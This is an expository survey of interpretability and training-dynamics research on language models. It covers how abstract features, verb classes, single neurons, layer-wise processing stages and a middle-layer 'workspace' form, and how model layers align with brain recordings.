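In November 2026, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted trees to real corpora in *What's in a Tree?*. Their "tree-gram" predicts the next token by merging neighboring positions in stages until they cover the whole context. It learns the hidden vectors at the nodes through training rather than taking them from a grammar. On TinyStories, tree-grams came close to the best achievable loss for contexts of up to about eight tokens, and beat older methods based on word sequences. On longer contexts, up to the 32 tokens tested, they fell behind deep transformers.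 Larger tree-grams narrowed the gap, and Das and colleagues note that poor training methods could account for some of it. Trees of this kind are therefore a good approximation for a phrase or short sentence, but a worse one for longer text.

The shape of the tree mattered surprisingly little. Das and colleagues compared seven shapes, which differed in where along the sequence the merges happened, and all of them ended at nearly the same loss. For two that placed the merges at opposite ends, the best losses were 1.85 and 1.81. This is consistent with the claim that prediction benefits from combining neighbors in stages, whichever neighbors are combined first. If the model had needed to find one correct tree for English text, the wrong shapes should have produced noticeably higher losses. In another experiment, the model could use any of 36,720 shapes for each sequence. It mostly used a few,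 and the researchers could remove up to 95% of the merges with little loss of accuracy. The shapes it used most changed with the random seed, and Das and colleagues draw no conclusions about grammar from them.

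## How training forms abstract features, and in what order

Gradient descent groups words as a side effect of correcting errors. The simplest possible language model gives each word $w$ a vector $h_w$ and predicts the next word from that vector alone. Every candidate $v$ for the next word has an output vector $u_v$, and its score is $u_v^{\top}h_w$. Each training example moves $h_w$ toward the output vector of the word that came next and away from the output vectors of the words the model expected. On average over the whole text, the move is proportional to

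$$\Delta h_w\propto\sum_v\big[P(v\mid w)-\hat p(v\mid w)\big]\,u_v$$

where $P$ is how often $v$ really follows $w$ and $\hat p$ is the model's estimate. An untrained model makes about the same prediction after every word, so at first only $P$ distinguishes one word's move from another's. *Doctor* and *nurse* come before many of the same words, such as *said* and *examined*, so their vectors move in similar directions. Word2vec works on this principle, with neighbors on both sides of the word. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, argue that diffusion models learn in a similar way, by grouping strings of symbols that occur in similar contexts.

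The formula also suggests why a concept such as gender gets a direction of its own. Early in training, the vectors for *queen* and *king* move apart by

$$\Delta h_{\text{queen}}-\Delta h_{\text{king}}\propto\sum_v\big[P(v\mid\text{queen})-P(v\mid\text{king})\big]\,u_v$$

Compared with *king*, *queen* makes *herself* more likely as the next word and *himself* less likely, and *woman* has the same effect compared with *man*. To that extent, the step from *king* to *queen* is parallel to the step from *man* to *woman*. But *queen* also comes before *bee*, and *woman* doesn't, so the steps won't be exactly parallel.

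### The abstraction score

How nearly parallel such steps become, and when, is the subject of a theory by Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*. Their main example has two concepts with two values each: shape (square or circle) and color (red or blue). Let $\mu$ be a network's average activation for one of the four combinations. The shape direction can then be measured separately in each color:

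$$u_{\text{red}}=\mu_{\text{red square}}-\mu_{\text{red circle}},\qquad u_{\text{blue}}=\mu_{\text{blue square}}-\mu_{\text{blue circle}}$$

The abstraction score of shape is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\alpha=\frac{u_{\text{red}}\cdot u_{\text{blue}}}{\|u_{\text{red}}\|\,\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}$$

The score is 1 if the network represents shape the same way regardless of color, 0 if the two directions are perpendicular, and negative if they oppose each other. It therefore measures how consistently the network represents one feature when another changes.

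A high score matters in practice because it lets a probe transfer. Suppose researchers build a shape probe from red objects only, using $u_{\text{red}}$ as its direction, and then apply it to blue ones. Along this direction, the average blue square and the average blue circle are a distance $\alpha\|u_{\text{blue}}\|$ apart, so each lies half that distance from the midpoint between them. If the blue objects scatter around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of errors is about

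$$P_{\text{error}}\approx\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\|u_{\text{blue}}\|}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the averages are four standard deviations apart. The probe then makes about 2% errors at a score of 1, 16% at a score of 0.5, and 50%, which is pure guessing, at a score of 0. The formula assumes that the researchers move the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the blue objects. A probe with its old threshold could do worse.

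What lowers the score is anything peculiar to one combination of shape and color, like the bees that follow *queen*. With $s=\pm1$ for shape and $c=\pm1$ for color, any four averages can be written as

$$\mu(s,c)=g_0+s\,g_S+c\,g_C+sc\,g_{SC}$$

The shape directions are then $2(g_S+g_{SC})$ for red and $2(g_S-g_{SC})$ for blue. Yang and colleagues assume that the components are perpendicular, which gives

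$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu},\qquad \nu=\frac{\|g_{SC}\|^2}{\|g_S\|^2}$$

So $\nu$ compares the peculiar part of the representation with the part that both colors share.

### How depth raises the score

The inputs and training targets have abstraction scores too. On a black background, replacing a red square with a red circle changes only the pixels' red values, and replacing a blue square with a blue circle changes only their blue values. These two changes are perpendicular, so shape has a score of 0 in the raw pixels. If the target is the label "square" or "circle", shape has a score of 1 in the targets.

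For a network with $L$ hidden layers and no nonlinear functions, Yang and colleagues derive the score that the last hidden layer approaches after very long training:

$$\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha^{(L)}=\frac{1}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\text{inputs}}+\frac{L}{L+1}\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha_{\text{targets}}$$

The inverse hyperbolic tangent appears here because $\operatorname{arctanh}\alpha$ equals $-\tfrac12\ln\nu$. Each layer multiplies the ratio $\nu$ by the same factor, so inputs, hidden layers and targets are evenly spaced on the arctanh scale. If the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.8, their values on that scale are 0.203 and 1.099. A single hidden layer is halfway between them, at 0.651, which is a score of 0.57. With five hidden layers, the last one reaches 0.949, which is a score of 0.74.

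| Hidden layers | Inputs | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.20 | 0.57 | | | | | 0.80 |
| Five | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The first layer of the deep network is less abstract than the only layer of the shallow one. With more layers, abstraction increases in smaller steps, and the last layer is closer to the targets.

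Depth helps only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the targets scored 0.2 and the inputs 0.8, each extra layer would lower the final score. This condition matters for generative models because nobody prepares clean targets for them. In this theory, a classifier trained on perfect shape labels reaches a score of 1 whatever its inputs. A language model's target is whichever token came next, which is noisy, so the theory gives no reason to expect perfectly parallel directions.

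The derivation also assumes that the output layer is always the best possible fit to the hidden layers, that the layers grow in step with each other, and that the data are symmetric between the two values of each concept. None of these conditions holds exactly for real networks.

### Shared structure first, exceptions later

The same equations describe how the score changes during training. While the weights are small, each component of the representation grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the product of its strengths in the inputs and the targets. In the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 and one hidden layer, the shared part of the shape representation grows about 13 times as fast as the peculiar part. When the shared part has grown by a factor of 1,000, the peculiar part has grown by a factor of only about 1.7. The shared part then grows more slowly as it fits the targets,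 and the peculiar part slowly catches up.

If the initial weights are small enough, the abstraction score therefore overshoots, rising almost to 1 and falling toward 0.57 only much later. Yang and colleagues prove that the time it spends near 1 grows without limit as the initial weights shrink, so in a training run of ordinary length, a temporary peak could look like the final state. Networks that start with large weights stay in the lazy regime, where features barely change, and their score never exceeds the final value.

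### Nonlinear networks

Real networks apply a nonlinear function at each layer. Yang and colleagues found that two common types of function generally make features less abstract. In very wide networks with one hidden layer, they compared the score just before the nonlinear function with the score just after it. For leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers or sets them to zero, and for the S-shaped error function, the score after the function was never further from zero than the score before it, and was generally closer. This result covers only one step of the computation, so a nonlinear network's features can still become more abstract from layer to layer if its weights add more abstraction than the nonlinear functions remove.

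The choice of activation function also changes what the final score depends on. With the error function, the results resemble those of the linear theory. With ReLU, the score depends more on the inputs and less on the targets, and even perfect targets produce a score of 1 only if the inputs' score is not negative. Yang and colleagues conjecture that this may help explain why ReLU-like functions work well for next-token prediction, where the targets are noisy but the inputs have much usable structure.

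They tested the theory on small ResNets, a type of convolutional network, trained on computer-drawn pictures of colored solids. Networks with more layers had higher scores in their last layer. Within an eight-layer network, the score rose from layer to layer. Networks with larger initial weights reached lower peak scores. All three results agree with the linear theory, although ResNets are nonlinear and the pictures also varied in size, viewpoint and background color.

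They tested the nonlinearity result in large pretrained models. They replaced the nonlinear function in a single MLP with one that leaves its input unchanged, then measured the score in the residual stream right after it. In DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images, this raised or preserved the shape score at every layer. In the language model Gemma 4 E2B, they measured 18 concepts using 80 word pairs each, such as *man* and *hombre* for English versus Spanish. The score rose for all 18 concepts, and probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point on average.

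These tests do not establish whether abstraction rises with depth in generative models. DINOv3's scores did rise with depth, but it does not generate images, and the Gemma measurements come from the last layer only. The linear theory makes such a rise plausible in a language model, but it still has to be measured directly.

### From token frequencies to long contexts

Checkpoints from real training runs show that language models learn simple statistics of text before they form features. Nora Belrose and colleagues reported in 2024 that neural networks generally learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. For text, the simplest statistic is how often each token occurs, followed by how often pairs of tokens occur together. A model that has learned only token frequencies predicts *the* or a comma everywhere. Once it has learned pair frequencies, it can predict *York* after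 *New*.

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2026) studied when features appear. They trained crosscoders on language model checkpoints, with one dictionary for all the checkpoints, so they could follow each feature as it developed. Most features began to form around the same point in training, and features for more complex patterns came later. They divide training into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase, in line with earlier work on transformers. They also traced task performance to individual features and found that changes in the features helped cause changes in performance.

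A crosscoder can find a feature only after the feature has a fairly consistent direction. A model might act on a distinction before then, weakly or in a form mixed with other features. The starting points that Ge and colleagues measured are therefore best read as the times when features become distinct.

In diffusion models, the clearest evidence is that output becomes consistent over longer ranges as the amount of training data grows. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model, where every rule is known. They then had each model generate 1,024 new strings and counted how many obeyed the rules at each level. Models trained on little data obeyed only the lowest-level rules, so neighboring symbols fitted together but the string as a whole was invalid. Models trained on more data also obeyed the higher-level rules. The amount of data needed to learn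 the rules at level $\ell$ grew as $m^{\ell+1}$, where $m$ is the number of synonyms per symbol, so with four synonyms, each further level takes four times as much data.

For two-level strings, a simple program that grouped synonyms by their correlations needed about as many examples as the diffusion models did. This supports the idea that the models also learn from these correlations. As expected, the networks' hidden layers stopped responding to synonym swaps as the training set grew, first to swaps at the lowest level and then to those at higher levels.

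The experiments varied the size of the training set rather than training time, but when Favero and colleagues repeated them with fresh examples at every step, the levels appeared in the same order as training went on. They also report that diffusion models trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and ImageNet, a large set of photographs, produced text and images that were consistent over longer distances when given more data or longer training. These results confirm that the range of consistency grows, but they can't show that the models found hidden symbols level by level, because real text and photographs have no known rules to check against.

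### Classes of verbs before single verbs

A model that learns simple things first might learn how *give* behaves, then how *sell* behaves, and only later that both are verbs of transfer. Some linguists believe that children learn this way, by storing examples and gradually generalizing from them. Others believe that children form general categories early. *Humans and transformer LMs* (Jian and Manning, 2026) tested which account better describes how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, learns.

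They collected sentences from Wikipedia that contained a verb and a preposition, and cut each one off before the noun that followed. After *gave free burritos to the*, the next word should be someone who receives things, such as *public* or *family*. After *goes to the*, it should be a place, such as *airport*. For each verb, Jian and Manning averaged the model's predictions over all its sentences, then compared the averages $A$ and $B$ of every pair of verbs by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

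$$D_{JS}(A\|B)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(A\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(B\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(A+B)$$

Here $D_{KL}$, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, is zero if the model makes the same predictions after both verbs. If learning starts with single verbs, the divergence between *give* and *sell* should grow early. If it starts with classes, that divergence should stay small while both verbs diverge from *go* and *walk*.

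The model followed the second pattern. It separated 35 verbs of transfer, such as *give*, from 36 verbs of motion, such as *go*, about 50 training steps before it began to distinguish verbs within each class. For two other classes, with verbs like *speak* and *spray*, both kinds of difference appeared at the same time. Individual verbs never diverged first. The gap between the transfer and motion classes peaked at step 3,000, but verbs within the same class kept diverging until training ended at step 400,000.

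Jian and Manning also checked whether the text alone could have produced this pattern. They built a model that only counts which words occur near each verb, and fed it more and more text. Its verbs first diverged in idiosyncratic ways and fell into classes later. The network's early classes thus depend on how it learns as well as on the text it is trained on. A likely reason is that a network shares its weights across all words, so an example with *give* also changes its predictions for *sell*, whereas the counting model keeps a separate list for each verb.

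These results conflict with the other findings less than they seem to. Favero and colleagues order rules by how much context they span, while Jian and Manning order knowledge by how many words it covers. A rule can span only a few words and still apply to a whole class of words. In GPT-2 small, the distinction between verbs that need an object and verbs that don't appeared within 100 steps, and the verb classes appeared after more than 100. Relative clauses such as *the person that they sold the land to*, where the verb depends on a distant noun, appeared only after about 1,000. So the model learned short-range patterns before long-range ones, each for many verbs at once. Frequency may explain part of this order, because relative clauses are rarer.

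Grouping words by context, as in the Random Hierarchy Model, also produces classes rather than a list of separate words. The theory of Yang and colleagues has the same order, in which the part that contexts share grows first and the exceptions grow later, although English verbs are very different from squares and circles.

Jian and Manning's result is harder to reconcile with the general claim, reported by Barez and colleagues, that features for individual tokens form before abstract ones. But a transformer has a separate vector for every token from the beginning, so it can tell *give* from *sell* before that difference affects any prediction. Jian and Manning measured predictions, not activations, in one small model and one language, though with three random starting points. To find out whether verb-class features form before verb-specific ones inside the model, researchers would have to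 track features and predictions in the same training run.

The model learned relative clauses with verbs like *speak* at about step 950, but with verbs like *give* only at about step 1,900. It had generalized within each verb class but did not yet have a single rule for relative clauses.

### What single neurons come to represent

Directions and verb classes each involve many neurons. A neuron in a transformer is one entry in the long list of numbers inside an MLP, and researchers have disputed for years whether single neurons represent recognizable things. One neuron in an early image classifier responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

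Superposition works because most features are rarely active. Three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, reading out the other two gives −0.5 each, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero removes this error. When two are active together, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. If each feature is active one percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together in only about one percent of the cases in which any is active. The network can therefore represent three features in two dimensions with only occasional errors. But the three directions cannot all line up with the plane's two axes, so a neuron that corresponds to an axis responds to several features that may be unrelated.

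A neuron can also respond to several features without superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. Two neurons can represent two perpendicular features without superposition, but if those features lie at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes, each neuron responds to both. Neurons that respond to several features are therefore weak evidence that a network represents more features than it has neurons.

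In an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes further, arguing that most neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He helped find the circuit that was first used to argue for superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that interpretation was a mistake, because no later neuron reads the combination back out.

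His alternative is what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron grows new branches during training. One neuron began as a detector for the letters *iy*, extended to *diy*, and finally responded to *do it yourself*, which doesn't contain *iy*. Each step led to something close by, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might take it for a mixture of a spelling and an unrelated phrase. The neuron also moved from spelling toward meaning while staying in the same place in the network.

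In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each sign counts as a pole. About 7% of poles have two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, but acknowledges that his estimate depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

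He also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier where many of the original examples were found, using later improvements in network design but the same size and training data. Almost no neuron in the original's last layer was easy to interpret, but he reports that 99–100% are in the new version. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for different kinds. If superposition were the main way of saving space, the smaller networks should have had neurons that combined cars with unrelated things.

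*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's more technical companion, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those MLPs raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have a single function, or one that far outweighs the others, but some are truly polysemantic.

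In a reply titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) objects that these sparsity figures come from one model. Tests on 23 open models measured how many neurons each model must keep on every token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons also looked selective partly because the model had already sorted similar tokens into the same MLP. These results are good reasons to doubt that large models are simple to describe, but the tests didn't examine whether each neuron has one job. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of the 90% claim.

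*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) partly supports Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct looks polysemantic by its inputs because it responds both to a question about a password cracker and to one about a Gospel. But in both cases it adds *John*, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist. The finding doesn't show that each neuron has only one job, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions.

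Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for space is greater, but not in the MLPs, where interference would cause too much noise. If this is right, researchers could read MLP neurons directly but would still need dictionaries for the residual stream. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, writes that nobody outside the leading labs knows whether Goodfire's methods work on models whose designs are secret.

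Correctly labeling every neuron would not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce one prediction. Anthropic's interpretability team long sought such an explanation by splitting models into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey announced a change of course in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), partly because safety work now needs interpretability to explain models' unwanted behavior and catch it as it happens. The team now favors research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's activations for reasoning it does not write down. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

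## From word pieces to concepts and back to words in a language model

In the linear theory of Yang and colleagues, depth makes features more abstract only if the training targets are more abstract than the inputs. A language model takes in tokens and must produce one, so its last layers can't simply continue the abstraction of the middle ones. A model that has detected sarcasm in a restaurant review must still produce the next token, which may be only part of a word.

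### Joining word pieces

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that a language model processes a prompt in four stages. The model first joins word pieces into words and names, then builds features that depend on context. In the second half of its layers, it converts these features into candidates for the next token, and at the end it narrows the choice. The researchers' evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models with at most 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy, since stages sometimes overlap.

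To recognize *photoperiodism*, a model has to copy information from the first pieces of the word to the last one. Early attention heads should therefore concentrate on nearby tokens. Lad and colleagues found that the share of attention going to the previous five tokens is higher in early layers than in later ones. The first layer seems to be a special case. When they removed it, the models' predictions scattered over many tokens, and they concluded that this layer works more like an extension of the input vectors than like an ordinary layer.

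Probes also suggest that a language model takes a few layers to assemble a word's meaning. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) gave the 28-layer model Llama-3.2-3b short texts such as *An apple*. He trained classifiers on each layer to detect 20 properties, such as being edible, that people had listed for 300 objects. Accuracy peaked in layers 2 to 7 rather than at the input. Bogdan writes that the model may first have to combine the pieces of a word, or that the input vectors may be arranged to suit syntax more than meaning.

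### From grammar to the meaning of words

For years most evidence about the order of later steps came from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap. In 2019 Ian Tenney, Dipanjan Das and Ellie Pavlick trained probes on BERT's layers and found that grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, could be read from earlier layers than properties of meaning. Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah reported a similar order that year. Almeida, Zhu and Ning (2026), in *Conceptual Hierarchies within LLMs*, point out that such results are only correlational. BERT also differs from today's text-generating models, which use only the words to the left.

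Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, extended layer-by-layer probing to ten models, five like BERT and five text generators with 14 to 32 billion parameters. They took 58 properties of English words, most of them from human ratings or reaction times. The properties include how often a word occurs, how concrete it is, how pleasant people find it and how strongly it suggests a smell. For each property and layer they fitted a linear probe and measured its selectivity, with shuffled ratings as the control task. They then summarized where in a model each property is easiest to read by a center of mass,

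$$\mathrm{COM}=\frac{\sum_\ell (\ell/L)\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\Delta_\ell$ is the selectivity of layer $\ell$ minus that of the model's worst layer.

Word frequency and related properties had their center of mass in early layers, while concreteness, pleasantness and social meaning had theirs in later ones. The order was similar across models, with a rank correlation above 0.3 for every pair of models and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type. No property was most readable in the final layer of any model. In the text generators, less than 1% of the layers where a property was most readable were in the last fifth of the model.

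Where a property appeared in the network depended heavily on how Tikhomirova and Wulff presented the word. When they gave the models isolated words, the probes did worse and their results peaked more sharply and in later layers. When they averaged each word's activations over 50 real sentences, selectivity stayed at 80–90% of its maximum through large parts of the network. So the properties have an order, but most layers contain most of them. All 58 are properties of single words, so the study doesn't show where a model represents anything about a whole sentence.

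Bogdan also used texts such as *A church and organ* to test whether Llama-3.2-3b represents two things as related, and texts such as *Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken* to test whether it can distinguish a valid analogy from a scrambled one. Relations were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12, and analogies slightly later, in layers 10 to 15. Both were easiest to read in later layers than the meanings of single words.

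When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler after the text and probed the last filler word, the same information was still readable, but in deeper layers. This fits the idea that deep layers gather information from a wide context. But the information was as narrow as before, such as whether two objects near the start of the text belong together. So a deep layer can carry a simple fact over a long distance without making it more abstract.

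Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, found a comparable division in reasoning tasks, where lower layers represent the identity of each stimulus and higher layers represent the abstract context behind it. When they trained the higher layers toward this arrangement, the models more often developed inference that generalizes. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) instead reports that the middle layers combine information, while layers at both ends mainly preserve and pass on features of the input. That study used multi-step calculations and rules that had to carry over to new wording, and it supported the division by intervening on layers and attention heads.

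### Features shared across languages

Translation changes the words but leaves the meaning mostly intact, so it is a good way to test whether a feature is independent of specific wording. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of *small* in English, French and Chinese, then traced the features that led to each answer. Features for smallness, opposites and largeness contributed to the answer in all three languages. Other features represented the language of the prompt and, near the output, helped select a word in that language.

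Lindsey and colleagues also compared the features that were active on the same passages in different languages. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small at both ends, where features depend on the words of one language. The larger of two models shared more features across languages. The traced paths are approximate because the researchers used a simplified replacement for the original network, but exchanging features in the original changed its answers as expected. Almeida and colleagues cite separate work by Clément Dumas and others, whose patching experiments on translation also found concepts that do not depend on the language.

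### Three blocks of layers in Claude models

Neither kind of evidence shows where abstract content begins and ends in a large model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues investigated this with the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say. They mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. They sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered each by its depth as a percentage, from 0 to 100.

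At each layer, the lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues compared layers by the pattern of similarities among these directions. Two layers are similar if, for example, *dog* is close to *wolf* and far from *tax* in both. By this measure, the layers formed an early block covering about the first third, a long middle block and a short late block. The transitions between blocks were more gradual in some models, and sampling only 25 layers makes the transitions look sharper than they are.

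Four further measurements helped locate the boundaries. The first is how often the top words in the readout include the token that the model predicts next. The second, excess kurtosis, is near zero when the readout's scores follow a bell curve and high when a few words score far above the rest. The third is how often the top word stays the same over nearby positions, compared with shuffled positions. The fourth is the share of the residual stream's dimensions that the lens directions spread over.

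| Measurement | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the next token | Near zero | Rises slowly | Jumps |
| Excess kurtosis | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Persistence over positions | Near chance | High | Falls toward chance |
| Spread of lens directions | Small | Large | Rises further |

Together these place the start of the middle block at about 38% of depth and its end at about 92%. Within this block, the readouts show abstract content that persists from token to token and differs from both the input and the next output. Gurnee and colleagues call this content a workspace, after global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once.

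In one example, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy *The old painting hung crookedly on the wall* while silently working out 3² − 2. At the word piece *ook*, the readout first contained *arithmetic* and *math*, then *nine* in later layers, then *seven*. In the last layers it switched to *edly*, the piece that completes *crookedly*.

The lens reveals only part of what the middle layers hold. The content it shows accounts for at most 10% of the variation in activations, and the features outside it are mostly low-level ones for syntax and bookkeeping. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but the word *adjective* never appeared in the readout. Related words did appear, at three positions in the same passage, when the model was asked what part of speech came next. The model must have used the grammatical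 information in both cases, so that information is still present where abstract concepts begin.

All four measurements use the lens, which may miss content in early layers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary at 38% could therefore reflect the method rather than a change in the model. To check, they needed a measurement that does not use the lens.

### Settling on one reading

They obtained it by giving the model an input halfway between two words. In sentences such as *My sister has always wanted to visit*, followed by a country, they replaced the vector for the country's name with a blend of two countries' vectors, $(1-\alpha)e_B+\alpha e_A$. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, and increased $\alpha$ from 0, which is pure $B$, to 1, which is pure $A$. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved along the line between the two pure cases:

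$$p_\ell(\alpha)=\frac{\big(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)\big)^{\top}\big(h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\big)}{\|h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\|^2}$$

In early layers, this number rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so the activation was roughly as mixed as the input. From about 38% of depth onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly at some threshold. If the threshold is an even blend, an input that is 40% country $A$ gives about 0.4 in the early layers but nearly 0 in later ones, as if the sentence had named country $B$. Even with the most ambiguous blends, individual prompts ended up near one country or the other.

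This result strengthens the case for the boundary because it does not depend on the lens and the change occurs at about the same depth. However, the evidence covers only country names, and no real text contains a blended vector. Further tests are needed to show whether natural ambiguities, such as *bank* before the context settles its meaning, resolve at the same depth.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory behind the comparison, wrote the commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown the all-or-none entry into the workspace that the theory predicts. They proposed presenting inputs of graded strength and checking whether responses rise steadily in earlier layers but jump at a threshold in later ones. They now describe the blended-input results as a quick transition to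 one possibility in the later layers, though they still list full proof of all-or-none entry as an open point.

Their other reservations concern how the middle block differs from a workspace in the brain. Brain activity can sustain itself through loops, whereas a transformer computes each token in a single pass, where depth is at best a substitute for time. The content that the lens reveals lies along directions in the same units that carry everything else, so the middle layers are not a separate module for abstract thought. About 25 lens directions are active at once, well above the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory. But when the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer.

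Dehaene and Naccache also describe an experiment that distinguishes the role of the beginning of the band from that of its end. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing the direction for *France* late in the band made the model less likely to say *France* under both instructions. Removing it early in the band barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked, but when asked for a different country, the model failed to avoid *France* about five times as often. The early copy thus seems to help the model follow an instruction about France, while the late copy seems closer to an intention to say the word.

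### Middle layers and brain recordings

Brain recordings provide evidence for a middle phase in quite different models. Researchers can fit a linear map from a layer's activations to the brain activity of people listening to the same words. The better the map predicts new recordings, the more the layer and the brain have in common. Maps from middle layers usually predict best. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) investigate why in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*.

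Cheng and colleagues related the fit to intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent ways a set of activations can vary. A rolled-up sheet of paper, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of two even though it occupies three dimensions. The researchers studied six language models from the older OPT and Pythia families and three speech models. Their brain data came from three people who listened to about 20 hours of podcasts in an fMRI scanner and nine people with electrodes on the brain who heard one half-hour podcast.

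In the language models, intrinsic dimension peaked in the middle layers, close to where probes for semantic properties did best. Probes for surface properties did not show this pattern. The layers that best predicted brain activity were 40–70% of the way through the model, usually at or next to the peak in intrinsic dimension. Across all layers of the language models, intrinsic dimension and how well a layer predicted brain activity had a rank correlation of 0.88 for the scanner data and 0.83 for the electrode data. The peaks in intrinsic dimension and brain prediction developed together during the training of Pythia 6.9B.

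Next-token prediction kept improving up to the last layer, while the fit to brain activity declined after the middle layers. This counts against an alternative explanation, that brains and language models are alike because both predict upcoming words. If that were the reason, the layers that best predict the next token should also best predict brain activity.

High dimension alone does not make a model's features match brain activity. Cheng and colleagues built random features of rising dimension from the same words, and their correlation with brain activity leveled off at about 0.04, while the best model layers exceeded 0.1 at a lower dimension. They also trained a speech model to predict brain scans, which raised both its intrinsic dimension and its semantic content. They conclude that rich features of meaning cause both the high dimension and the match with the brain, but counting dimensions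 cannot identify those features.

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports little evidence that early layers match brain regions that process sound and deeper layers match regions that process meaning. The ranking of brain networks by how well a model predicted them stayed largely the same from layer to layer. This result is compatible with one middle layer fitting most language regions best, which doesn't require layers and regions to line up one by one.

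### How strict is the order?

If layers formed a strict hierarchy, narrow concepts should appear in earlier layers than the broad ones that include them, such as *soda* before *beverage*. Almeida and colleagues tested this in six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They used the model Grok-3 to arrange animals, foods and trees from a standard dictionary database into hierarchies, and a human annotator checked the resulting prompts.

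They used patching. The model processes a description that ends with *turmeric*, and they save the activation at that word. The model then processes *The color of a cherry is*, and they replace the activation at *cherry* with the saved one from the same layer. If the score for *yellow* rises, that layer holds usable knowledge about turmeric. For each concept, they averaged the positions of the five layers with the largest effects, giving more weight to larger effects. They then compared the averages for narrow and broad concepts.

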